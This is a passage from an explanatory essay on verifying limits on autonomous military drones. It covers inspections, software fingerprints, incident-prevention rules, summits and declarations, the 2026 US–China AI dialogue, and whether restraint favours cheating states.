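Inspectors would start by counting the robots themselves. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, and satellites could watch the silos. Small drones are much easier to hide. If each boxed drone took up a tenth of a cubic metre, 10,000 of them would fit in about 15 large shipping containers. Inspectors could next visit the factories and look for the computer chips that autonomy requires.

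| What inspectors count | What they learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drone bodies | How many machines a base holds | Whether a person picks the targets |
| Factories | How many drones a country could build | Which drones from a civilian factory go to the army |
| Data-centre chips | Whether a country could train very large AI models | Small models that run on a cheap onboard computer |
| Antennas and cables | Whether an operator could steer the drone | Whether an operator actually does |

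Rules on autonomous robots are hard to check by counting chips. A few companies make the chips that train the largest AI models, so governments can partly track them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed making such chips save occasional records of a model during training for inspectors to check later. But a drone that recognises tanks needs far less computing power. The Jetson computers found in Russian drones are available to students, so a limit on them would affect thousands of harmless projects.

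Finally, the inspectors would have to examine the software. The state would object, because an enemy that knew how the drones recognised targets could learn to fool them. Suppose the state agreed anyway, but had put banned software on 1 percent of its drones. Inspectors who checked 100 drones at random would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one with the banned software, and checking 300 would raise the chance to about 95 percent.

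These figures assume that the state doesn't prepare for the visit. If it installed legal software on every drone the night before and restored the banned version the next day, the inspectors would find nothing, however many drones they examined. A software update might take minutes, whereas putting extra warheads on missiles requires moving heavy objects, which takes time and may attract attention.

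### Partial methods of verification

Inspectors could also use digital fingerprints, and a special chip in each drone could report the fingerprint of the drone's software between visits. But the state being checked would probably have built the drone, so inspectors would need to trust that the chip controlled the weapon and that the state hadn't added a second computer.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking individual attacks instead in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Their method works roughly as follows:

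1. The weapon records what the operator saw and the command to attack.
2. The state keeps the record secret but gives a treaty organisation its digital fingerprint.
3. If someone later questions the attack, the state shows the record to inspectors.
4. The inspectors check that it matches the fingerprint, which would reveal any later change.

The state could keep its methods secret unless an attack was questioned. But it could invent an operator's approval before making the fingerprint, or leave some attacks out. Even a genuine record of the operator's approval wouldn't show whether the operator had time to think.

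Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that states could limit things outsiders can observe, such as a machine's physical features and behaviour. A treaty could restrict the range or explosive load of armed drones without mentioning their software. These restrictions would limit the damage any armed drone could do, including one flown by a human. Armies would lose some useful weapons, but inspectors could measure what the treaty restricted.

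### Rules for incidents between machines

In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses between their navies, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea. It required ships to stay clear of each other's formations and prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed on signals and met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side could have. Sean Lynn-Jones judged it a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985).

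In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. For example, two rivals might agree that their robot boats would stay 500 metres from crewed ships and broadcast a signal identifying themselves as uncrewed. They might also agree that a robot could defend itself but would need a person's approval to launch a larger attack.

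Each side could detect many violations without inspecting the other's software. Radar would show a boat that came within 500 metres. If a missile left a base three seconds after an incident, the rival would have good reason to think nobody had approved the launch. A state could hide this by adding a two-minute delay, but the delay would slow the exchange and give leaders a little time to act.

Such rules work best where the two sides meet often and neither wants a fight. They wouldn't stop a planned attack. They also need to specify what happens to a lost or captured robot. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it a few days later after US protests. A rule requiring the quick return of such robots would have given both governments a simpler way to end the dispute.

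### Summits and declarations

Governments have also tried to agree on good practice without a treaty. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

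The United States issued a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The endorsing states promise that senior officials will oversee the most dangerous uses and that armies will be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off. China and Russia haven't endorsed it. Nobody checks whether states keep these promises, but shared standards could still help allies that buy the same robots or fight together.

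Even non-binding resolutions can be contentious. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved one on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and another on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### Hotlines and the US–China dialogue

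The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An incident involving robots would leave even less time to persuade the other side to talk.

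The players in RAND's robot exercise wanted a channel to China in place before a crisis, and the United States and China have begun to create one. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway", according to the headline of *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

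Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China had launched their AI dialogue. It is supposed to prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The public accounts don't specify which incidents would count or how quickly a warning would have to arrive.

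Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

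Even if both leaders accept Bessent's wording, it leaves a large gap. A general could order an operation and let robots choose every target within it. A clash could also grow through a series of small automatic responses, none of them a major operation by itself. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that governments still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI mistakes could start or escalate a war. Writing some together in the dialogue could help the two sides discover where they interpret the same promise differently.

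Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written text and a test of the warning channel would be better evidence of progress than another general statement about human control.

### Whether restraint favours cheaters

Opponents of limits often argue that a careful state would obey them while its rival cheated and gained an advantage. Earlier agreements give this argument some support.

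| Agreement | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships are hard to hide | It limited battleships for over a decade, until Japan left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| US–Soviet missile treaty (INF), 1987 | Inspections and satellites | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, but Washington later accused Russia of cheating and withdrew |
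| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | No inspectors | States have largely complied |

States that cheated on past arms agreements sometimes gained little, and an agreement could still be useful despite the cheating. The Soviet biological weapons programme gave Moscow little usable advantage over a nuclear-armed United States, and the missile treaty removed thousands of weapons before it collapsed. But autonomous drones are useful in ordinary battles, so secretly breaking a limit on them could gain a state much more.

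The protocol on blinding lasers is the closest legal precedent, because states adopted it under the same convention before the weapons were common. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because armies could do without those lasers, while autonomy helps them attack through jamming and fight with fewer soldiers.

States may leave a treaty because they fear a rival outside it, even when no member has cheated. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the anti-personnel mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face the same pressure to leave.

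A state could quickly break rules against drones choosing their own targets by changing the drones' software, but a rival with similar hardware might be able to do the same within days. The rival would need software it had already tested, however, and a country that keeps such software ready gives up little by accepting the rules. A state that follows the rules could instead invest in defences that work against any drone, whether or not a person is steering it.

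The argument about cheaters is therefore strongest against a ban where compliance depends on software that rivals cannot see. It is much weaker against rules about distance, identification signals or keeping robots out of an agreed area, because a rival can see many violations and stop complying in return. Those rules would still not limit how many robots each side could build.
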